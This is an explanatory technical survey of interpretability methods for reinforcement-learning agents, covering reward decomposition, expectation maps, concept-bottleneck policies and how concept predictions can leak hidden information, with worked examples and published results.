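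They also ran the policies many times to estimate the true totals, and found that the predictions had a small average error by the end of training in all three domains. In Cart Pole the error rose at first, because an agent that drops the pole at once has a short future that is easy to predict. Some predictions were impossible despite the small average error. In one Tug of War position, the 131-feature agent predicted negative numbers of surviving units.

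### Whether a sound explanation is complete

To explain why an agent prefers action a to action b, Lin and colleagues list the differences between the predicted totals for the two actions, Δ, and give each difference a weight, W. They call the explanation sound if the weighted differences account for the whole gap between the Q-values:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = W₁Δ₁ + W₂Δ₂ + … + WₙΔₙ

If C merely multiplies each total by a constant and adds the results, those constants are the weights. For other functions, Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients. This method moves in a straight line from b's totals to a's, and averages how strongly C responds to each total along the way. The average becomes the weight:

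Wᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂C/∂xᵢ at the point x_b + α(x_a − x_b)) dα

Here x_a and x_b are the lists of predicted totals for the two actions. The weighted differences always add up to the gap, apart from a small numerical error.

Suppose C multiplies two totals, which are 3 and 2 for action a, and 1 and 1 for action b. The Q-values are 6 and 1, so the gap is 5. Integrated gradients gives weights of 1.5 and 2, and since the totals differ by 2 and 1, the first contributes 3 to the gap and the second contributes 2. If we instead raise the first total from 1 to 3 before changing the second, the first contributes 2 and the second contributes 3. This explanation meets the definition equally well, but it makes the second prediction the main reason for the choice. The definition is one equation with many unknown weights, so it doesn't determine which prediction mattered most.

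A sound explanation also need not be true of the world. Lin and colleagues call their explanation of the same Tug of War decision sound, even though it included negative numbers of units. It is sound by their definition, because the agent did base its Q-values on those numbers.

The design is a strict bottleneck, so information can affect the agent's choice only through the predictions. Anyone with all the exact totals and a copy of C could reproduce that choice. The explanation of a single preference contains much less information, because its weights apply to one pair of actions in one situation, and C may respond quite differently elsewhere. It also doesn't cover how the predictions were made, so it can't show whether the agent predicted a crash because of the ground or because of a shadow.

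When there are many features, Lin and colleagues shorten the explanation further, to the smallest set of favourable contributions that outweighs all the unfavourable ones. In one Lunar Lander position, the agent preferred its main engine to its left engine mostly because of predicted speed and landing. The predicted landing alone outweighed all the unfavourable contributions, so the shortened explanation mentions only that. A reader would not learn that speed also counted heavily. A sound explanation can therefore be incomplete, even though the full set of exact totals determines the choice.

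Such an explanation can still expose faults. In Cart Pole, an agent near the right edge of the track pushed left, and the main reason in the explanation was the edge. When Lin and colleagues mirrored the situation, the agent pushed left again, towards the edge it was about to cross, and the explanation was mostly about the angle of the pole. They concluded that the agent had not learned how much the left edge mattered. In Tug of War, an agent facing an unfamiliar opponent had enough money to defend its lower base but saved most of it and lost. Its Q-values had rested mainly on damage it expected to inflict in the upper lane. Its usual training opponent had probably never beaten it with such an attack. A parallel head could not have supported diagnoses like these, but Lin and colleagues picked the cases themselves and did not test whether other people would find such faults.

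### Recording expectations during training

Among works that explain an agent's behavior through expected outcomes, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 16 that describe future situations and 10 that describe rewards. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that it is impossible in general to extract such expectations from an agent after training.

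Their proof uses a game of two moves without discounting. The first move earns nothing and leads to either an upper or a lower position. In both positions, the better second move earns 2 points and the worse one earns 1, so going up and going down are both worth 2. Someone who knows only that the starting position is worth 2 can't tell which way the agent expects to go. Since different futures can produce the same value, no method can recover the expected future from the value alone.

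The argument is limited, because a person who also knows the rules of the game and all of the agent's Q-values can simulate its best moves, with only ties left unresolved. Yau and colleagues answer that such a simulation shows what will happen, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. They trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded hands, and it stopped drawing cards too early. Its recorded expectations showed that it did so because it overestimated how often another card would take it over 21. A simulation with a fair deck would have shown the true risk and missed the agent's mistake. In comments published by NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that Yau and colleagues had engineered this case. The reviewer thought such mismatches probably do matter in realistic settings, but wanted more experiments to show it.

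To record expectations, Yau and colleagues keep a belief map H alongside the table of Q-values. For each situation and action, H holds the expected discounted number of future visits to every other combination of situation and action. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it updates the map with the same learning rate α and the same next action a′:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(r + γQ(s′, a′))

H(s, a) ← (1 − α)H(s, a) + α(1ₛₐ + γH(s′, a′))

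The term 1ₛₐ adds one visit to the current combination. Multiplying the expected number of visits to each combination by its reward and summing the results gives the Q-value at every moment of training. The proof of this consistency result is by induction. Both tables start at zero, so the equality holds at first. If it holds before an update, multiplying the second line by the rewards turns it into the first, so it also holds afterwards.

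The agent never uses the belief map to choose actions, so in this respect the map resembles a parallel head. But an ordinary parallel head can learn from different cues than the policy, whereas the map and the Q-values are updated together from the same experiences. These matching updates matter more than the equality between the Q-values and the map's reward-weighted sum, because visits to situations without a reward add nothing to that sum. The map could be wrong about all of those visits and the equality would still hold.

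The guarantee requires tables that start at zero and rewards that depend only on the situation and action. Neural networks start with random weights, so the equality fails from the outset, and Yau and colleagues warn that their method could then attribute the wrong intention to an agent. The map also grows quickly because it needs an entry for every pair of situation-action combinations. For Cart Pole, they had to divide the continuous range of positions, speeds and angles into 162 cells.

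### Forecasting what a finished policy will do

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns to predict the consequences of an agent's policy without changing the agent. For each action, the method estimates the expected outcome at each of the next H steps, assuming that the agent follows its usual policy after that action. An outcome can be a reward or an event, such as running out of fuel. For an event, the estimate is a probability. The method first learns the expected total over one step, two steps and so on up to H, then subtracts neighbouring totals to get the expected outcome at each step. Because it learns totals, it can use data from exploratory play, so it can also predict what would follow an action that the policy would never choose.

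This does not contradict the impossibility argument of Yau and colleagues, because the method gathers new experience instead of deducing the future from old Q-values. If Ruggeri and colleagues had applied it to the blackjack agent that stopped too early, accurate forecasts would have shown the true chance of going over 21, not the exaggerated chance that made the agent stop. The forecasts are useful for judging whether an action is safe, but they are not the reason the agent chose it, since deleting them would leave the agent and its performance unchanged.

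Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi that uses fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast was that the taxi would pick up its passenger after 4 or 5 steps and drop them off after 9 or 10. With 9 units, the taxi would most likely refuel first and reach the passenger after about 18 steps. Comparing the two forecasts reveals a fuel threshold in the policy that would be hard to find by watching the taxi drive.

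The forecasts leave out the value beyond H steps, which is at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) in size if rewards lie between −1 and 1. A steady reward of 1 reaches that limit. Temporal reward decomposition keeps this remainder in its last element, but here the agent doesn't need it to act, so the method drops it.

The taxi's world is small enough that Ruggeri and colleagues could compute the exact probabilities and compare them with the forecasts, which was not done for the Atari forecasts. The mean squared error was below 0.0006 for every type of event, and the researchers judge the explanations reliable. But the largest error in a probability ranged, depending on the event, from 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the policy chose and from about 0.21 to 0.78 for actions it did not choose. Explaining why the taxi went south instead of east also requires a forecast for east, so these comparisons rely partly on the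 less dependable forecasts.

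## Concept layers inside a policy, with and without a side channel

The agents of Towers and of Lin choose actions from predictions about the future. A policy can also choose them from named facts about the present, such as whether an opponent is within reach. Zabounidis and colleagues built concept policy models of this kind for teams of robots. They start with an ordinary policy network, cut it in two and insert a concept layer at the cut. The part before the cut turns the observation x into features, h = e(x). From these features the network computes two lists of numbers:

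p = q(h), the j predicted concept values

v = m(h), the k unlabelled values of the side channel

The part after the cut computes the action a = π(p, v) from both. In the hard version k is 0, so the action depends on the concepts alone. In the soft version k is above 0.

Training reduces a combined loss of the same form as for a parallel head:

L = L_reward + λ · L_concept

The first term falls as the policy gives more probability to actions that turned out better than expected. The second term adds up the errors of all the concepts. It uses squared error for quantities such as distances, and a variant of the usual classification error that works better with rare categories for concepts that are categories. A program with access to the simulator supplies the true concept values at every step.

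The action depends on p, unlike in an agent with a parallel head, so the gradient of L_reward also passes through the concept layer. This lets the policy learn to use the concepts, but it may also push extra information into them. Lin and colleagues avoided this pressure by updating their two networks separately, whereas Zabounidis and colleagues trained everything together.

### Hard and soft policies in a game of tag

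Zabounidis and colleagues tested the two versions in a game between equal teams of robots, where attackers try to reach a goal and defenders try to stop them. A robot can remove an opponent from play by tagging it when close to it and facing it. Only the defenders learn. The attackers sweep along the left side, sweep along the right side, or move at random.

The researchers chose five concepts: whether an opponent is within range, which opponent to pursue, which strategy the attackers are following, and the relative angle and distance of each opponent. The hard policies predict all five, while the soft policies predict only range, target and strategy, so any other information they use must pass through the side channel. With two robots per team, a soft policy has 9 numbers for concepts and 23 for the side channel. With five per team, it has 18 for concepts and 78 for the side channel.

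The table gives the defenders' win rates. In the corrected games, a program replaced every wrong concept value with the true one at each step.

| Game | No concepts | Soft | Soft, corrected | Hard | Hard, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2, simulated | 19% | 51% | 55% | 83% | 84% |
| 3 against 3, simulated | 16% | 55% | 57% | 74% | 80% |
| 5 against 5, simulated | 31% | 32% | 40% | 78% | 86% |
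| 2 against 2, real robots | 35% | 10% | 0% | 25% | 95% |

In simulation the predictions were mostly right, so correcting them changed little. On real robots, which accelerate and turn differently from the simulated ones, the hard policy predicted the wrong target 92% of the time and the wrong strategy 53% of the time. It won 5 of 20 games without corrections and 19 of 20 with them. A hard policy passes only its concept predictions to the layers that choose actions, so the corrections replaced everything its actions depended on. Evidently the part of the network that recognises concepts was at fault, and the part that turns concepts into actions still worked.

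The soft policy won 2 of 20 games without corrections and none with them. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that its side channel carried information distorted by the move to real robots, which nobody could correct. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the side channel, because the soft policy also lacked the angle and distance concepts. The hard policy, which has no side channel, also failed to benefit when the researchers corrected only range, target and strategy. It won 20% of its games on real robots, no better than without corrections. A clean test would give both versions all five concepts and vary only k. The sample is also small, and of all the changes that corrections produced, only the rise from 25% to 95% was statistically significant.

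Zabounidis and colleagues also trained hard policies on range, target and strategy alone, and these won 23% of simulated games with two robots per team and 27% with three. The soft policies, which predict the same three concepts and differ only in having a side channel, won 51% and 55%. The soft policies must have been getting useful information from outside the concepts, and someone reading their three predictions would have missed it. However, results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points in games with two robots per team.

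The researchers also forced concepts to particular values to see whether behaviour changed as the concepts' names suggest. When they set the strategy to "left" in a hard policy, the defenders moved left to intercept, whatever the attackers were doing. Setting the range concept to "within range" sharply raised the probability of a tag. Making both defenders pursue the same target lowered their win rate. A change in the expected direction is better evidence than just any change, because it suggests that the policy treats the value roughly as a person would read it. Zabounidis and colleagues still caution that the concepts "do not provide full transparency" into the policy's decisions.

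### What whitening removes

If the side channel contains a second copy of a concept, the policy can read the copy and ignore the labelled value. To discourage this, Zabounidis and colleagues whiten the two lists of numbers before the policy receives them. Whitening rescales and mixes a set of variables so that each has the same variance and no two are correlated. Let X hold the values of p and v for a batch of situations, with mean μ, and let D and Λ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. Then the whitened values are

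X′ = D Λ^(−1/2) Dᵀ (X − μ)

Multiplying by Dᵀ expresses the data along uncorrelated directions, and Λ^(−1/2) scales each direction to a variance of 1. D then rotates the data back, which keeps each whitened value as close as possible to the original. The concept loss applies to the whitened values, which keeps each labelled position matched to its concept.

In practice, the concepts and the side channel are only partly decorrelated, because the researchers compute the matrix by an iterative approximation and stop after two rounds. More rounds made training unstable.

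Complete whitening would still remove only linear dependence. Suppose a concept p gives the position of an obstacle as −1 for the left branch, 0 for none and +1 for the right branch, each equally likely, and the side channel carries p², which is 1 if there is an obstacle and 0 if there is none. Their covariance is E[p³] − E[p]·E[p²] = 0, so whitening only rescales them, even though the concept completely determines the side channel. A robot could use the side channel to decide when to slow down for obstacles, and it would then still slow down if an engineer overwrote the concept with 0.

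A stronger method might make the side channel fully independent of the concepts, but the policy could still act on it. For example, the delivery robot turns right for obstacles and also for people, and its side channel could report whether somebody is standing in the left branch. People and obstacles occur independently, so this side channel is already independent of the concepts, yet it determines which way the robot turns whenever the fork is clear of obstacles. Independence makes an edit to a concept easier to interpret, because the side channel holds no copy of the old value. It can't make the concepts complete, and stopping the side channel from affecting the action would defeat the side channel's purpose.

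### Replacing every prediction with the truth

Leakage is still possible without a side channel. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, tested for it in policies of this kind. The agents play games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments. Like the hard policies in the game of tag, they train on a reward loss plus a weighted concept loss, but their inputs are small images.

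The test used one game, Clean Up, where agents harvest apples that grow only if somebody clears pollution from a river. The concepts are the agents' positions and orientations and the locations of the nearest pollution and the nearest apple. At every step, Grupen replaced all of each agent's predicted concepts with the true values and let the policy choose its action from those. If the policies had been relying heavily on information hidden in their predictions, the reward should have dropped sharply. Grupen reports a "very slight" drop in average reward over 100 games for each of five random seeds, and shows it in a plot without stating a number. Grupen concludes that some leakage exists but that the agents are mostly learning the concepts as intended.

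The result does show that the policies did not need hidden information to earn most of their reward. After the replacement, they could act only on correctly labelled facts, and they earned nearly as much as before. If a policy had a side channel, the same result would be much weaker evidence, because the policy could still get hidden information through that channel.

The fall in reward could still understate the leakage, because the replacement both removes hidden information, which should lower the reward, and corrects errors, which should raise it. The correction may be large in Clean Up, where each agent sees only a five-by-five window of cells and has to guess at anything outside it. If better information raised the reward by 8 points and the loss of hidden information lowered it by 10, the reward would fall by only 2. The small fall might also have nothing to do with leakage, because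 a policy that has always received uncertain estimates may act a little worse when it receives exact values.

Average reward also barely reflects rare situations. Suppose somebody stands in the left branch at one fork in 200, and the delivery robot's head leaks this by outputting 0.30 instead of 0.10. Replacing both numbers with a single true value for "clear" changes the robot's turn at no more than one fork in 200, so it hardly changes the average reward. But those are the forks where an overseer would most want to know what the robot responds to. Counting the changed actions and checking where they occur would reveal more than the average does. The leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues are another way to measure the hidden information.

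Grupen ran another check in a cooking game where two agents bring tomatoes to a pot and deliver soup. In some policies, Grupen blocked the reward gradient from reaching the concept predictor, so the predictor learned only from the concept labels. These policies got about as much reward as policies trained jointly, which suggests that the joint policies' success did not come from information that the reward gradient had pushed into the concepts. Like the separate updates of Lin and colleagues, this check doesn't rule out leakage.

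Policies trained with a concept loss also matched the rewards of ordinary ones in every game, as long as the concept weight λ was at most 0.5. Grupen takes this to show that the set of concepts is sufficient for the tasks. That would follow if each predicted value carried information only about the concept it is named for, but a policy whose predictions also carried other information could match an ordinary one too. Larger weights made the agents worse, and at λ = 5 and above the reward fell to zero in all but the simplest setting because the concept error dominated training.

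### Displayed concepts that the policy ignores

Even in a strict bottleneck, the policy need not use all of the concepts. Grupen trained pairs of cooking agents in a kitchen with ingredients and pots on both sides. One pair divided the work, with one agent fetching tomatoes while the other carried dishes. When Grupen overwrote each agent's concepts about its teammate, the reward collapsed. In another pair, each agent cooked on its own side, and the same edit did not affect the reward. The agents in both pairs predicted where their teammates stood and which way they faced, so an overseer reading those predictions could easily have assumed that both pairs were coordinating.

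For the cooperating pair, Grupen then overwrote the teammate concepts one at a time. Only overwriting the teammate's orientation lowered the reward. To test whether any input unlike those in training would have had this effect, Grupen repeated the edit with typical predictions for a common orientation and with altered versions the agent would rarely produce. The reward fell in both cases. Policies trained without the orientation concept relied mainly on whether the teammate was carrying soup.

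Grupen interprets this as a brittle convention between the two agents. Another possible explanation is that the predicted orientation also carries information about where the teammate is heading or what it is holding, which overwriting the value would also remove. Replacing the prediction with the teammate's true orientation would help distinguish these explanations, because it would keep the orientation and remove the other information. But Grupen reports the replacement test only for Clean Up.

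### Restoring corrupted concepts

*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) trains concept policies with far fewer labels than earlier methods, which need the true concepts at every training step and can therefore require millions of labels. It collects situations from the current policy, gets labels only for those where several concept predictors disagree, and trains the predictor on them. It then freezes the predictor while the rest of the policy learns from rewards, so the reward error never alters the concept values. This cycle repeats throughout training. LICORICE needed between 300 and 5,000 labels in five environments: a pole-balancing task, two grid worlds, and the Atari games Boxing and Pong.

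To find out how much reward was available, Ye and colleagues trained a separate policy on the true concepts alone. The LICORICE policies came close to its reward in all five environments. This supports a list of concepts better than matching an ordinary network would, because the comparison policy has no predictions that could carry extra information. It shows that a policy can do well on these tasks using only the listed concepts. A given policy may still use other information, but it has less to gain from doing so than the soft policies in the game of tag, because those policies lacked the two most important concepts.

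Ye and colleagues then tested whether people could correct the policies in four of the environments. They first damaged the predictions by adding random noise to the pole-balancing concepts and changing each concept in the other environments with a probability of 20%. The reward dropped considerably. Next they set each concept to its true value on its own to measure how much this helped, then restored the concepts cumulatively in order of how much each had helped. The reward rose as they restored more of them.

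These policies have no input besides the concepts, so damaging the concepts was bound to hurt any policy that uses them. The experiment therefore rules out a policy that ignores its concepts and shows which concepts matter most for the reward. It is a poor test for leakage because the rising curve only shows an improvement over damaged predictions. A leaky policy could improve in the same way and still do worse than it did with its own undamaged predictions, which is the comparison Grupen made. Ye and colleagues also give two examples from a grid world with a locked door, where changing only the concept for whether the door is open changed the agent's next action.

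### Concepts that nobody named in advance

In all the experiments so far, people chose and named the concepts, as they did for SCoBots, a family of game agents that act on properties of the objects on the screen. In *Prism*, an algorithm produces the concepts. It freezes the encoder of an agent trained to play Go on a 7 × 7 board, then groups many positions into 64 clusters by the similarity of their encoder features. A new policy learns to play from the cluster number alone. This policy won 99.1% of its games against a standard Go program, compared with 98.5% for the original agent.

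When *Prism* replaced the clusters assigned to positions, the chosen move changed in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. In the median position it changed four times out of five, but some positions were insensitive to the replacement, perhaps because they left few moves to choose from. The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁵ is evidence against the hypothesis that the cluster has no effect on the move, but that hypothesis could hardly be true of a policy that receives nothing else. In this design the rate mostly depends on how often two clusters lead to different moves, and it doesn't measure how much information bypasses the clusters.

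Another test in *Prism*, more informative about individual clusters, replaced the agent's move with a random legal one whenever a chosen cluster came up. Doing this for cluster 16, which covered 15.4% of positions, cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. Cluster 47 came up more than twice as often, but randomising its moves cut the win rate only to 90.6%. An overseer who judged importance by how often a concept appears in the log would have wrongly ranked cluster 47 above cluster 16.

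A cluster number has an advantage over a predicted probability, because it has no decimals that could carry extra information. With 64 clusters, it can give the policy at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits about the board. But cluster numbers are harder to interpret. When the range concept in the game of tag changes to "within range", a person can predict more tagging and check whether it happens. They can't make a similar prediction when cluster 16 changes to cluster 47, because nobody has said what the clusters mean. The clusters also depend on the algorithm's random starting point. Groupings from different starts had an agreement score of only 0.21, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

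A high win rate also does not show that the clusters describe the game. One agent in *Prism*, trained to imitate the Go program, put every position it met during play into the same cluster. Its policy therefore always received the same number, yet it won 98% of its games, apparently because the opponent is weak against a fixed pattern of play. In the Atari game Breakout, an agent that had earned 15.1 points per life earned 0.3, the same as random play, when it had to play from cluster numbers. The right move depends on the ball's speed and direction, which the clusters did not capture.

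### Labels added after training

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, try to give readable names to concepts that agents have learned without labels. Their agents cooperate in StarCraft battles, and each has 16 concept slots. After training, the researchers measure how strongly each slot influences the network's reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as a particular enemy or the agent's own state. They then match each part to a different slot to maximize the total influence. In one trained model, this named 11 slots, including slot 2 as "enemy unit 1 tracking".

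Each slot also has an estimated probability that its concept is present. Sun and colleagues fixed this probability at 0 or 1 for one slot at a time and ran ten games for each setting. Each game was a battle of three units against five, which the unmodified agents always won.

| Label given to the slot | Wins with presence at 0 | Wins with presence at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy unit 3 tracking | 0% | 30% |
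| Agent's own state | 0% | 60% |
| Enemy unit 1 tracking | 10% | 20% |
| Movement direction | 10% | 70% |
| Teammate 1 monitoring | 90% | 80% |
| Teammate 2 monitoring | 90% | 90% |

The other five named slots fell in between, with win rates from 60% to 90%. Some slots clearly matter a great deal, but the differences among the weaker ones mean little, since a 90% win rate is one loss in ten games.

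It is harder to say what the edits removed. A slot passes on a list of 16 numbers, which the network computes as

c = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

Here p is the probability of presence, c⁺ is the list for "present" and c⁻ is the list for "absent". At each step, the network recomputes both lists from everything the agent has observed so far. Setting p to 0 selects the "absent" list, which can still contain detailed information about the battle. A small fall in the win rate may therefore mean that the information survived the edit. A large fall may mean that the agent needed the concept, or only that it had seldom received an unmixed list before.

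The slots also have enough capacity to keep everything in their input. There are sixteen slots of 16 numbers each, or 256 numbers in total, and the network computes them from a 64-number summary of the agent's history. Part of the training even rewards the slots for keeping enough information to reconstruct the whole observation. So although the label "enemy unit 1 tracking" names the part of the observation that the matching assigned to slot 2, the slot may carry much else. Sun and colleagues offer some support for the label. In one episode, the slot's activation fell as enemy unit 1 moved away, rose when it came close again and dropped sharply when it died. This shows that the slot follows the enemy, but the policy could be using other information in the same slot.

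### Influence without completeness

In all these designs, changing the concepts changed what the agents did, at least for some concepts and in some situations. However many of these edits succeed, they don't test whether the concepts are complete. Testing that requires holding fixed what a person would read from the concepts while varying everything else.

A policy with a side channel can still have a high rate of changed actions, so a high rate is not even a rough guide to whether the concepts capture everything that drives the policy. Suppose the delivery robot has a side channel that detects people, and somebody is standing in the left branch at one fork in ten, independently of any obstacle. Switching the obstacle concept changes the robot's turn whenever nobody is there, which is 90% of the time. That is well above the 69.4% in *Prism*, where the policy has no side channel. But at one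 in ten of the forks without an obstacle, this robot turns right because of a person, which its concepts don't represent.

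## How a prediction can carry more than it says

Without a side channel, the policy learns about the scene only through the predictions, but their decimal digits can still encode information beyond what the predictions are labeled as describing.

Suppose the delivery robot comes to forks where the address on its parcel determines the right branch. Its one prediction head is for obstacles, and no head predicts the address. Obstacles and addresses are independent, and the four combinations are equally common. The head outputs these values:

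| | Parcel goes left | Parcel goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| No obstacle | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The screen shows "obstacle" for any value above 0.5, so it is correct every time. The policy turns right when the value is within 0.05 of 0 or 1, and left otherwise, so every parcel also goes the correct way.

To compute the leakage, let C be whether there is an obstacle, P the exact value and A the turn. The entropy H(A) is the average number of bits needed to settle which way the robot turns. It is 1 bit here, as for a coin toss. Knowing C leaves the turn just as uncertain, while knowing P settles it:

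I(A;C) = H(A) − H(A|C) = 1 − 1 = 0

I(A;P|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|P,C) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The second line is the leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage in a classifier the same way, with the correct label in place of the turn.

If an engineer overwrites each prediction with its true value, 1 or 0, the robot turns right every time, because both values are within 0.05 of an end of the scale. Half the parcels go to the wrong place, although the words on the screen haven't changed. Using the 5th and 95th percentiles instead doesn't help, because these are 0.02 and 0.98.

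Training does little to prevent such a code. The usual penalty for a yes-or-no prediction is −ln of the probability given to the true answer, which is 0.020 for 0.98 and 0.105 for 0.90. Compared with a head that always outputs 0.98 or 0.02, the code adds 0.043 to the average concept error, but it can cut the action error from ln 2, or 0.69, to nearly zero. If the robot is trained to minimize the action error plus λ times the concept error, the code lowers this total unless λ is above about 16. If the code used 0.97 and 0.03 instead of 0.90 and 0.10, that threshold would rise to about 135.

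Accuracy checks also miss information hidden in a prediction. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of an image model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young", and notes that such leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly hurt performance.

### Odd and even digits

Leakage can also arise when nothing in training rewards it. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this with MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5 and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Their classifier then had to decide whether a digit was odd or even from just two predicted concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true value of both concepts was "no" for every image, so a classifier that relied on the true values would have been right only half the time, but theirs was right 69% of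 the time.

Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the concept predictor first, without any labels for odd and even, so nothing in its training rewarded encoding that information. Its outputs carried the information anyway because they still varied slightly with the shape of the digit in each image. The researchers compared the outputs with the first principal component of the images, the single direction along which the images differ most. The correlation was −0.72 for "is a 4" and −0.67 for "is a 5". A model given only this component could tell odd from even 86% of the time, so even outputs that tracked it imperfectly were useful for telling them apart.

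Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, repeated the test ten times. Accuracy averaged 67.3% with the exact values and 50.5% with the values rounded to yes or no. They also built a simpler case with four clusters of points at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2, where the concept is whether a point is in the upper half. From bottom to top, the clusters' correct labels are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Each half contains both labels equally often, so the concept gives no information about the label. But a predictor of the concept has to measure roughly how high a point is, and the height reveals the label. Accuracy in this case was 85.6% with the exact values and 49.5% with rounded ones.

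The concepts don't have to mean anything. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues defined each concept by a random plane through the space of pixel values, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The classifier again had to tell odd digits from even ones, this time among 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy with true yes/no values | Accuracy with exact predictions |
|---|---|---|
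| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that received all the pixels was right 99% of the time. So if a designer adds concepts and accuracy rises, the new concepts may still be irrelevant to the task. The middle column also shows that a long enough list of yes-or-no answers describes much of the image by itself.

### Three ways to train a bottleneck

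A bottleneck has two parts, the predictor g, which turns the input into concepts, and the final part f, which turns concepts into an answer or action. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training them:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the true concepts and f learns to get the answer from the true concepts. The engineer connects them only afterwards.
- In sequential training, g learns in the same way, and f then learns from g's outputs.
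- In joint training, g and f learn together by reducing L_task + λ · L_concept.

As λ approaches zero, joint training becomes the ordinary training of a network without concepts. As λ grows very large, it approaches sequential training.

With independent training, g's outputs may contain extra information, but f was trained only on true values, so it had no chance to learn what the decimals mean. With sequential training, f can learn to use whatever extra information g's outputs happen to contain, as in the digit test. Joint training also changes g so that its outputs contain more of what f needs.

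*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) measured the difference on knee x-rays, where the task is to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. The researchers gave each model only one of the ten available concepts, and repeated this for all ten. The table shows the typical error in the grade (root mean square error). The last row is for a model that receives true concept values instead of predictions.

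| Training | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, using any one concept worked almost as well as using all ten. The value labelled as that concept must have carried most of what the network had learned from the x-ray.

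The sequential models stayed close to the true-value model, and Margeloiu and colleagues reasoned that sequential training gives the predictor no incentive to learn about the answer. That is correct, but the digit test shows that leakage doesn't require an incentive. A sequential model leaks more when the features that help g recognise the concept also happen to help f with the task.

Koh and colleagues found a matching pattern when they corrected predictions on the same x-rays. Without corrections, the independent model had a slightly larger error than the other two, at 0.435 against 0.418, but it had the smallest error when they replaced all ten concepts with true values. They also trained a joint model with λ at 0.01 instead of 1. Replacing that model's concept predictions with true values slightly increased its error, much as corrections sent the robot's parcels the wrong way.

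### Scores for leakage

Parisini and colleagues define two leakage scores. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the correct answer than its true value does. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do. As *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for concept models, describes them, the scores are averages of differences in mutual information. In bits and without any rescaling, they are

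CTL = average over concepts i of [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)]

ICL = average over pairs i, j of [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)]

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted value of concept i, cᵢ is its true value, and y is the correct answer. The parcel robot has a CTL of 1 − 0 = 1, and no ICL because it has only one concept.

A second robot shows what ICL adds. The lamp in a corridor is lit when exactly one of its two switches is up. The robot has a prediction head for each switch and should turn on its headlights when the corridor is dark. Its final layer adds the two predictions and turns the headlights on if the sum is above 0.75.

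| Switches up | First prediction | Second prediction | Sum | Headlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | On |
| First only | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 | Off |
| Second only | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Off |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.90 | On |

All eight predictions are right when rounded at 0.5, and so is every decision about the headlights. If the four cases are equally likely, one switch's position gives no information about the light or the other switch. But the exact value of either prediction identifies the row, so it reveals both the light and the other switch. CTL is 1 bit and ICL is 2 bits. If an engineer replaces the predictions with the true values, the sums become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the headlights are right only when both switches are up.

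The measure that Makonnen and colleagues use would be zero for this robot. The true switch positions together already determine whether the corridor is dark, so the exact predictions can't add anything about the answer. Corrections still ruin the robot's performance, because each prediction carries information that belongs to the other.

To check that their scores reflect something that matters in practice, Parisini and colleagues compared them with an intervention score, S_int, which measures how a model performs when true values replace its predictions. S_int is zero if the model does as well as a leak-free one would, and it rises as the model does worse.

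Parisini and colleagues found that CTL and ICL strongly predict how models behave under interventions, and do so better than earlier measures of leakage. An engineer can therefore learn something about how a model will respond to corrections without making any.

A leaky model can still have an S_int of 0. The parcel robot does, even though its CTL is 1, because it delivers half its parcels correctly after the corrections and a leak-free robot that knew only about obstacles could do no better. Comparing deliveries before and after the corrections would reveal the leak, since the share delivered correctly falls from 100% to 50%.

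In real networks, researchers have to estimate these quantities from data. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. Each classifier's error is the average of −ln of the probability it gave the right answer, and the leakage estimate is the first classifier's error minus the second's. They tested this estimate on artificial data with leakage set to 30 different levels. The estimates mostly rose and fell with the true level, but a few were negative, though true leakage can't be. An estimate slightly above zero is therefore weak evidence of leakage, and an estimate of zero doesn't rule out a small amount.

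### Four causes

Parisini and colleagues identify four causes of leakage. The first is weak supervision of the concepts, where the concept error counts for too little in training. The x-ray model that did worse after corrections had a λ a hundred times smaller than the standard one.

A second cause is that a prediction's values can carry more information than the concept requires. Whether there is an obstacle takes at most one bit, but the parcel robot's head uses four different values, which can carry up to two bits. A 32-bit number can carry far more.

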